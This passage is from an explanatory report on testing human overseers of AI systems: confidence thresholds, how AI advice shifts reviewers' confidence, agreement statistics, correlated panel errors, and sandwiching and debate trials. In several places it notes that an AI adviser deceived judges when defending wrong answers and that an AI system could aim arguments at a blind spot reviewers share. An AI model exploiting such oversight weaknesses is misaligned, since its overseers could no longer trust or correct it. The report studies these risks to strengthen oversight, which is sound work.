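| 90% | 320 | 2 | 2.0% | Yes |
| 80% | 360 | 6 | 3.3% | No |
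| 50% (all checks) | 400 | 14 | 5.4% | No |

The company sets the threshold at 90%. It must list the thresholds it will test before it scores the answers, then test them in order and stop at the first failure. The procedure can then accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes by luck, which has at most a 5% chance. The company therefore doesn't have to divide the 5% among the thresholds, as it would if it tested them separately. The first threshold must leave at least 143 checks, because with fewer, even a record with no errors can't meet the standard.

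Escalating doubtful checks reduces *coverage*, the share of cases that the overseer still decides. Here coverage is 80%, so one check in five goes to the specialist. If the escalated checks are spread randomly across reviews, about two thirds of five-check reviews will need the specialist at least once. The specialist must also meet the standard on the escalated checks, which are probably the hardest. Coverage can be far lower than 80%. In a 2026 debate experiment, keeping only the confident judgments raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but retained only 28% of all judgments.

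Jung and colleagues' results show why the margin for chance matters. The researchers randomly split a dataset of summaries 1,000 times, each time using 500 cases to set thresholds that aimed for 90% agreement with people.

| Method | Verdicts kept | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Take GPT-4's confidence at face value | 90% | 42% |
| Choose the lowest threshold for GPT-4 at which the observed error looks acceptable | 58% | 48% |
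| Use the upper bound, with two cheaper models judging first and GPT-4 only when they are unsure | 56% | 91% |

The method was allowed to fail in 10% of runs, so its 91% success rate matches the theory. Choosing the threshold by observed error kept slightly more verdicts but failed about half the time, because it didn't account for chance variation in the 500 cases.

The method needs several changes for a human overseer. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with the human majority, but the software company needs to know whether the verdicts are true, so it must rely on cases with known answers. It should also calculate the bound separately for checks that should pass and checks that should fail. Otherwise a reviewer might meet a combined bound by escalating her doubtful rejections, while confidently passing the few checks that should have failed.

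A human overseer's confidence also has to be measured differently from a model's. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence, the AUC on one dataset was only 0.55. They raised it to 0.72 by showing the model examples of how different people judge, repeating the question five times and measuring how much the answers agreed. A person would remember her earlier answers, so the company has to rely largely on the confidence she states. People also tend to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, which leaves few confidence thresholds to choose from.

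A reviewer may also misreport her confidence when her answer has consequences. If escalating a check annoys a busy specialist, a reviewer who knows that the threshold is 90% can say 90% to avoid escalating. If she fears blame, she may escalate too often. The company should keep the threshold secret and reward reviewers for reporting their confidence honestly. For example, in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged images of blood cells, and each participant's chance of a $4 bonus was 1 minus their Brier score.

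Finally, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the test cases. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on texts from some AI models, applied them to texts from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. But the models that wrote those texts weren't trying to mislead the judge. An AI system defending a wrong report might give answers that leave the reviewer confident, so that case needs to be tested separately.

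### How AI advice changes confidence

A threshold remains valid only while a given level of confidence reflects the same chance that the overseer is right, and working with an AI system can change that. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 alongside an AI system and 40 alone again. The AI system was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average, while the participants alone were right about 64% of the time.

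During the second stage, participants' confidence moved towards the AI system's, and some of the change remained after they stopped working with it. Their accuracy did not change. Most were already overconfident but less confident than the AI system, so the shift worsened their calibration. At first, the more accurate participants were also slightly more confident, but this link disappeared once they had worked with the AI system.

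A similar drift would undermine the software company's rule. Suppose the reviewer starts to say 90% wherever she used to say 80%. A threshold of 90% would then keep 360 of the 400 checks that the company used to choose the threshold, instead of 320, and would let through six mistakes instead of two. The only visible change in her work would be that she escalated less.

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an AI model's answers without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which asked people to estimate whether a model's answers were right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants had an AUC of about 0.59, while the models' internal probabilities scored at least 0.75. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched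 the models' internal confidence. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are now old, so the figures may not apply to a security specialist.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident when the AI system's advice was correct, but the system's stated certainty affected their confidence more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI model's uncertainty. People who saw it marked on individual words were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on the relations between ideas.

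People also misjudge how well they perform with AI help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events and gave AI-written advice to a random half of one group. The advice increased their confidence in the AI system and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI-written plan, and participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with AI help. The participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points.

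Some evidence is more reassuring. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 for people who had only an AI assistant. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person answered only six questions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people gradually learned to correct for an AI system that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it expressed more confidence.

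The company should therefore set the threshold after the reviewer has worked with the AI system for a while, using the same screen and answer length as in the job. Asking for her confidence before she sees the AI system's is sensible but not enough, since participants in *As Confidence Aligns* did this on every case and their confidence still drifted toward the AI system's. The company can hide the AI system's confidence altogether. It can also tell her promptly whether her verdicts on practice cases were right, which reduced the drift in that experiment.

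### Whether calibration training helps

Training can make people less overconfident, at least for a time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

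A more recent study suggests that the training may simply lower confidence. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts were initially overconfident when giving ranges for city populations, and were better calibrated after the course. But they were already underconfident when judging true-or-false statements about the same subject, and became more so. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. With only the range task, the study would have found that calibration improved.

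A general drop in confidence would lead the software reviewer to escalate more often without getting better at choosing what to escalate. The same limitation appeared in the blood-cell experiment. Its 300 novices first judged 100 images and learned the right answers, then judged 100 more and saw an AI system's prediction after each, and finally worked alone. The AI system was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy, while the others saw either well-calibrated probabilities or none.

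Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. On the study's average figures, when they called an image 90% likely to be cancerous, the chance that it was cancerous was about 68% before they saw the AI system's predictions and about 77% afterwards. But they did not improve more than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, they had become more cautious in general without learning which cells they should be more cautious about.

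Shorter and cheaper training has had mixed results. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave people a score after every answer and a summary of their overconfidence after every block. Calibration did not improve in either of their two experiments, which had 610 and 871 participants. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in the exploratory study *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found modest gains from less than 30 minutes of training among 153 business students who forecast American football games over 11 weeks. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues found that little of the benefit of general training carried over to petroleum engineering.

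There is little evidence on how long the effect lasts. Kelly and Mandel retested half of their analysts within a day of the course, and the blood-cell experiment ended within a single session. A company that trains its reviewers should therefore test them again later. The training should use security reports rather than general-knowledge questions, and it should take place before the company sets the reviewers' thresholds.

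If a reviewer's doubts don't coincide with her mistakes, she probably needs teaching about the subject rather than feedback on her performance. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared these two kinds of training. Feedback reduced overconfidence, but people needed knowledge of the subject to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who is confidently wrong about one class of flaw therefore has to learn more about it.

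## Using agreement between raters when there is no answer key

Known-answer tests and confidence thresholds both need an answer key, and for some questions nobody can write one. Suppose the AI system proposes to rebuild a payment program on a new design and claims that this will make serious flaws rarer over the next ten years. Engineers can't create a test case with a known answer, and the software company can't wait ten years to see whether the claim is true. But the company can ask two reviewers to judge the same proposals separately and count how often they agree.

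When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

half the share of cases on which they disagree + the share on which both are wrong.

Without an answer key, the company can count how often two reviewers disagree, but it can't tell how often both are wrong. It can therefore use their agreement rate to disqualify reviewers, but not to certify them. In the running example, a reviewer may get at most 2.1% of checks wrong, so two reviewers who disagree on more than 4.2% of checks in the long run can't both meet the standard. Two reviewers who never disagree might always be right, or might make all the same mistakes.

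### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 100 outputs and flag five as faulty, with no overlap between their flags. They disagree on ten outputs and agree on the other 90, which is no better than chance. If each had flagged five outputs at random, both would approve a given output with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both would flag it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so they would agree on 90.5% of outputs on average.

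*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, so the reviewers agree slightly less often than they would by chance. If they had flagged the same five outputs, kappa would be 1. Kappa suits two raters who each put every case into one of a few categories, and a weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* points out that kappa assumes the raters work independently. If they discuss the cases first, a high kappa may only mean that one rater persuaded the other.

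*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 outputs, it also comes to about −0.05. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers. It would suit a company whose ten reviewers each see only some of the reports and grade flaws from "low" to "critical".

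The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance).

This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency by leaving out the variance between raters. Suppose one reviewer gives five programs risk scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a colleague gives the same programs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their consistency is 1, because they rank and space the programs identically, but their absolute agreement is only 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them reveals systematic error. However, the gap shows only that one reviewer scores higher than the other. If both score every program two points too low,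 the two versions give the same value, so comparing them misses the error.

### Why cut-offs guarantee nothing about error

Researchers often describe these coefficients in words. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* sets out Landis and Koch's scale, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". For the intraclass correlation, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's scale, on which 0.75 to 0.9 is "good".

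*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against labels for levels of agreement, such as those on the Landis and Koch scale. The labels are subjective, since a level that is acceptable for measuring the heart rate of recreational runners may be too low in medicine. Researchers also apply the scale to coefficients it wasn't made for, and usually ignore the margin of error.

*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* summarises McHugh's objection that calling a kappa of 0.61 "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. McHugh proposed a stricter scale on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The caution is sensible, but kappa is not a percentage of correct answers. If each rater divides their verdicts evenly between two options, a kappa of 0.61 means that they agree on about 80% of cases. Their average error rate is then at least 10% and could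 be far higher.

A stricter scale doesn't solve the problem, as two pairs of reviewers at the software company show. Both reviewers in the first pair meet the company's targets exactly, approving 5% of wrong reports and 90% of right ones, and they make their errors independently. Both reviewers in the second pair learned from a manual that leaves out one class of flaw. They approve every wrong report with a flaw in that class, which is 40% of all wrong reports, and judge everything else correctly.

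| | Competent pair | Pair with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports that each reviewer approves | 5% | 40% |
| Kappa if 10% of reports are wrong | 0.43 | 1 |
| Kappa if half of the reports are wrong | 0.72 | 1 |

Any cut-off above 0.72 would reject the competent pair and accept the dangerous one. The competent pair's kappa also rises from "moderate" to "substantial" when wrong reports become more common, although neither reviewer has improved. A company that compares kappas from different batches of reports may only be measuring how good the AI system was when each batch was produced.

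Raters can agree more closely than experts without being better judges. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and three AI models rated how well people supported someone with a personal problem. The median alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.60 among the models and 0.55 among the experts.

### Estimating error rates from overlapping verdicts

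With three or more reviewers, the company can try to estimate how often each one is wrong. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this, which they applied to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. Their model assumes that each case has a true answer that nobody observes, and that each rater has fixed false acceptance and false rejection rates. It also assumes that the raters' errors are independent among cases with the same true answer.

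The company first takes the majority verdict on each report as a provisional answer. It then calculates each reviewer's two error rates against those answers. Next, it uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each report is to be wrong, giving more weight to reliable reviewers. It repeats the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

The recalculated answers can differ from the majority's. Suppose 10% of reports are wrong and three reviewers each reject 95% of wrong reports and 10% of right ones. If two of them reject a report and the third approves it, the two explanations have these relative weights:

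- The report is wrong: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0045.
- The report is right: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081.

The report is therefore wrong with a probability of only about 36%, even though the majority rejected it.

It may seem surprising that anyone can find error rates without an answer key. A simpler case shows why it is possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each equally accurate on right and wrong reports, and define a reviewer's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who tosses a coin. If their errors are independent, then for any two of them

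2 × agreement − 1 = product of their skills.

If Ana and Ben agree on 82% of reports, and Carla agrees with each of them on 74%, the three products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. If everyone does better than chance, Ana and Ben must each have a skill of 0.8 and Carla 0.6, so Ana and Ben are each right 90% of the time and Carla 80%. Two reviewers wouldn't be enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two skills.

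All of this depends on independent errors. Suppose now that Ana and Ben learned from the manual that leaves out a class of flaw, while Carla knows about it and never makes a mistake. They review 1,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong, 40 of them because of the missing class. All three reject 60 reports, Carla alone rejects another 40, and nobody rejects the remaining 900. The Dawid–Skene method then gives these results:

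| | True rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports that Ana and Ben approve | 40% | 0% |
| Right reports that Carla rejects | 0% | 4.3% |

Ana and Ben appear to be perfect, and Carla, who was right every time, appears to be the only one who makes mistakes. If the company kept the two reviewers with the highest estimated accuracy, it would dismiss the one person who could catch the flaws that Ana and Ben miss. Checking how well the model fits the data wouldn't help, because it fits these verdicts exactly. The company would have seen the same verdicts if Ana and Ben really were perfect and Carla had wrongly rejected 40 sound reports.

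Errors can also coincide without a shared misconception, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose three reviewers are always right on 80% of reports and no better than a coin toss on the other 20%. Each is wrong 10% of the time. Any two of them agree on 90% of reports. From that agreement rate, the skill formula gives an error rate of 5.3%, about half the true figure.

The company can reduce these risks by choosing reviewers with different training and by adding some cases with known answers to calibrate the estimates. It should also have a specialist examine the cases where one reviewer dissents, since the dissenter may be right. But Ana, Ben and Carla might all have been wrong about some of the 900 reports that nobody rejected, so the company also needs to recheck a random sample of unanimous verdicts, with more time or a different method.

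### Comparing a reviewer with herself

The *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index* needs neither an answer key nor a second reviewer. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau built it from a ratio suggested by the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should give different scores to different cases, which they called discrimination, and similar scores to the same case each time she sees it, which is consistency. The reviewer scores every case at least twice, far enough apart to have forgotten her earlier answer. In its simplest form, the index is

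variance of her average scores for different cases / variance of her repeated scores for the same case.

Here are three reviewers who each score three programs twice for risk, from 0 to 10:

| Reviewer | Harmless program | Moderately risky program | Dangerous program | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the flaws accurately | 1, 2 | 5, 5 | 9, 8 | 37 |
| Gives everything a middling score | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
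| Judges by the length of the report | 9, 8 | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 37 |

The index identifies reviewers who can't distinguish the programs. But anyone who applies a wrong rule consistently will also score well. A reviewer who ranks the programs backwards because the harmless one happened to have the longest report gets the same score as an accurate reviewer.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, and the same is true of yes-or-no verdicts. A reviewer who contradicts herself on 10% of repeated cases must be wrong at least 5% of the time, whatever the right answers are. Repeating cases is cheap, so the company can use it to remove erratic reviewers before paying for anything else.

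### Certifying a panel

The company could also stop looking for one reviewer who is good enough and certify a panel instead. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

If they always make their mistakes on the same cases, the panel is right 80% of the time, and the company gains no accuracy by paying two extra people. Most panels will be somewhere in between.

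Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula for these intermediate cases. Each case has its own probability q that a judge gets it right, and the average of q is the judges' accuracy, p. The *error correlation*, ρ, determines how much q varies between cases. If ρ is 0, every case is equally hard, and if ρ is 1, the judges either all get a case right or all get it wrong. For values in between, q follows a beta distribution with parameters p × s and (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

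On a given case, the majority of three judges is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, and the panel's accuracy is the average of that expression over all cases. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2, the average of q² is 0.672 and the average of q³ is 0.5824, so the panel's accuracy is 2.016 − 1.1648, or 85.1%.

| Error correlation ρ | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 87.2% |
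| 0.5 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A modest correlation removes much of the benefit. With ρ at 0.2, five judges do worse than three independent ones, and even an unlimited number of judges would reach only about 92%. The company would gain more from finding reviewers who make different mistakes than from adding more of the same kind.

Yang and colleagues measured these correlations in juries of AI models, not people. When they asked the same model for several verdicts on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. On these comparisons, the formula that assumes independence typically mispredicted the juries' accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the corrected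 formula by 0.8. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found much the same in *SLMJury*, where small AI models marked students' answers. Voting added only 0.06 percentage points once the judges' accuracy was near 89%. People with different training and experience may well have less correlated errors than repeated runs of one model, but a company can't assume this about its own staff, particularly if it hired them all with the same test.

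The company also needs an answer key to measure ρ, because it has to know which verdicts were wrong. If it has one, it can skip the formula and test the panel as if it were a single reviewer. To show with 95% confidence that the majority approves at most 5% of wrong reports and rejects at most 10% of right ones, the majority has to judge 59 wrong reports and 29 right ones without a mistake. This test needs no assumption about how the members' errors are related. The certificate then applies only to that group of people and that voting rule, and it is little evidence of how the panel would do against an AI system that aims its arguments at a weakness all the members share.

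### Questions on which experts disagree

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI safety research involves many judgments that have no clear criteria and on which people are systematically unreliable. For example, researchers might deliberately train a small AI model to misbehave and run an experiment on it. Competent people may then disagree about how much evidence the result provides on whether a far more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

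Protocols such as debate divide a large question into smaller ones, and most assume that one person can judge each small question correctly, but some of these will be contested in this way. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true in this field.

Agreement among experts wouldn't show that they are right either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, so a panel of them would have had a high kappa. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley tested for the aether in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error. Consensus is even weaker evidence when the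 system was trained on human approval, because its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree when they score research proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

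| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Without the confidence filter, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, and discussion didn't help. The rise to 68% is based on fewer than one in five of the comparisons. For the final set, Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear.

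The 77% is an estimate of how often another expert would prefer the same proposal, not of accuracy. Each label comes from one researcher, and the estimate compares it with scores drawn at random from the other pair. A more common method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. If one proposal in each pair is better, and the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the skill formula implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time on the final pairs and about 62% before filtering. If they share misconceptions, they are right less often.

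The researchers may also have been able to make better judgments with more time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule confirms this, with about six minutes for reading and scoring and four for discussion.

Dropping contested cases makes the test cleaner, but the certificate then covers only questions that experts find easy. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a similar filter, in which at least three experts judge each pair and the pair is excluded from the main test as ambiguous if fewer than 60% agree. If the 60% refers to the share who side with the majority, the filter can never exclude a pair when three experts choose between two options, because at least two of them will always agree, even if they choose at random.

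Expert labels can also be wrong, and someone with better judgment than the experts then loses marks for disagreeing with them. The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' labels on 60% of pairs, but that figure alone can't show whether the model or the experts were right about the rest. The researchers cite other work that measures research judgment by later experimental results, and a company should also use measured outcomes wherever it can get them.

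### Incompetent raters or an ill-defined question

When two reviewers disagree, the company has to find out whether the reviewers or the question is at fault. One way is to ask the same people several questions about the same material. The three experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and feelings, with a median weighted kappa of 0.76. The kappa was only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences and feelings. The same people judged the same conversations, so a general lack of competence can't explain the difference. Understanding is harder to rate because raters have to guess whether it is there, while exploring often takes the form of a question they can point to.

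Another way is to record what the reviewers say when they discuss their disagreements. Baig and colleagues did this and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The remedies in this table are suggestions for a company in the same position.

| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% | More time, or a more careful reviewer |
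| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Teaching, or a narrower assignment |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | A written rule for weighing them |
| They expected different facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings | 23% | An experiment |
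| Other | 19% | |

Only about a quarter of the disagreements came from carelessness or missing knowledge, which better reviewers could avoid. About a third came from unclear texts, unclear instructions or different priorities. A competence test can't resolve those until the company decides what it wants, and selecting reviewers who agree would only hide that it hasn't decided.

When people disagree because they expected different facts, there is a right answer that nobody knows yet. A reviewer who turns out to be wrong may still have judged the evidence sensibly, so the company can learn little about her from one case. Over many cases, though, it can find out whose expectations are better.

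Two reviewers may disagree about the proposal to rebuild the payment program because one misread the design, because they give different weight to rare but severe flaws, or because they expect attackers to behave differently. The company can check whether each reviewer understood the design by asking factual questions with known answers. It can write down how to weigh severity against frequency. It can also ask each reviewer how likely a serious flaw is to appear within the next year, and score these forecasts when the year is over.

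## Trying out the overseer inside the protocol (sandwiching)

A reviewer who judges well on her own may judge differently once an AI system has given her its answer. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, ten people used web searches to answer 48 hard two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Another 106 people did the same research after reading an AI system's answer to each question. They knew the AI system was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They averaged 73% to 74%, but none did as well as the best two people without AI, and hardly any did as badly as the worst two.

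The researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, and ten is a small number. Still, one would expect this pattern if most people adopt the AI system's answers, whatever their own ability. A software company that chose its reviewer for her unaided accuracy could lose much of that advantage once she started work. It therefore has to watch her use the whole protocol, with an AI system that knows more than she does, on cases where somebody else knows the answer.

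### The design of a trial

Ajeya Cotra proposed such trials in 2021 and called them *sandwiching*. The AI system knows more about the task than the people under test but less than a group of experts. The people under test try to get reliable answers from the AI system without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental procedure. The procedure's long-term aim is to find a method reliable enough for people to use on the first attempt, when no expert is left to correct them.

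Researchers have created the knowledge gap by hiding a document from the people under test, giving them too little time to read it, or asking about subjects they never studied. The correct answers can come from experts or an existing answer key. To test the software reviewer, engineers could plant flaws in programs and give the AI system their notes, while she gets only what she would have at work.

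Her score in the protocol means little without three others to compare it with.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The overseer alone | She already knew the answers |
| The AI system alone | She accepted whatever it told her |
| The overseer with a simple AI adviser | The rest of the protocol adds nothing |

The comparison with the AI system alone is easy to neglect. Without it, a careful judge who scores 75% looks the same as someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time.

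### The first trials

Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI model. One group of five answered exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. Another group of five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

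| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, though worse than experts. The figures exclude one person from each group who beat the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%. Excluding them made sense because the trial tested whether people can supervise a system stronger than they are. A company can't exclude its best candidate, so it needs questions hard enough that she would fail them on her own.

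Bowman and colleagues also let participants see the right answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked, but an overseer at work doesn't get this feedback. Access to the model raised people's confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. Even when the group's weighted vote was at the top of the confidence scale, it was right only 81% of the time.

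The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* never saw the story. In each debate, two people who had read it argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. In the comparison setup, called *consultancy*, other judges questioned a single adviser whom the researchers had told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultations with people.

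When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the consultations, human advisers defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges even did better when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to give it away, and a reviewer tested against a clumsy liar will look more competent than she is.

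Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judges, and had a stronger version of GPT-4 write 16 drafts of each argument and submit the most persuasive. A program marked quotations as genuine if they matched the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The result might not hold without genuine quotations, because a debater could invent a different story to fit the wrong answer.

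### People who know what the AI system thinks

In both experiments with hidden stories, the adviser was wrong half the time, so judges gained nothing by deferring to it. In practice, an AI system is usually right and the overseer knows it. *Confirmation bias* tested people under that condition.

In its first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with an AI model. By design, the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. In the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, people answered correctly only 72 times (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning.

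Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the chat. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In the second study, the 106 people researched each question for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the AI system, but the list didn't help. After their research, people were more confident in the AI system's answer than before, even where it was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. People may have counted every true detail they could verify as support for the conclusion. A security report can likewise contain dozens of accurate statements and one false one, and a reviewer who confirms the accurate ones will feel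 that she has checked the whole report.

*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the exam data from the 2022 trial and found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Hard questions probably lead to longer chats, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with people having outperformed the model simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest.

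A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. The exam questions had four options, and people alone got 57.2% right. If they knew some answers and guessed the others, they knew about 43%. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked plainly. If it was equally good on the questions that people didn't know, deferring to it there would have given

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = about 76%.

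People scored 75.4%. They could therefore have reached that score without catching any of the model's errors, by using knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but people scored 77%, and their accuracy was unrelated to the length of the chat. People probably did more than defer to the model on those questions, and they could search the story to check its claims.

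### Debate against a wrong first belief

Judges who can't see the story they are asked about usually start with no opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who already had an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up. They took the true statements from reliable sources but didn't have specialists check the pairs.

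Participants first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy, they chose again. Together, the experiments produced 507 human judgments.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

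| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 62% | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 20% | 44% | 29% | 4% |
| Single adviser, correct general belief | 60% | 58% | 21% | 23% |
| Single adviser, wrong general belief | 38% | 34% | 19% | 22% |

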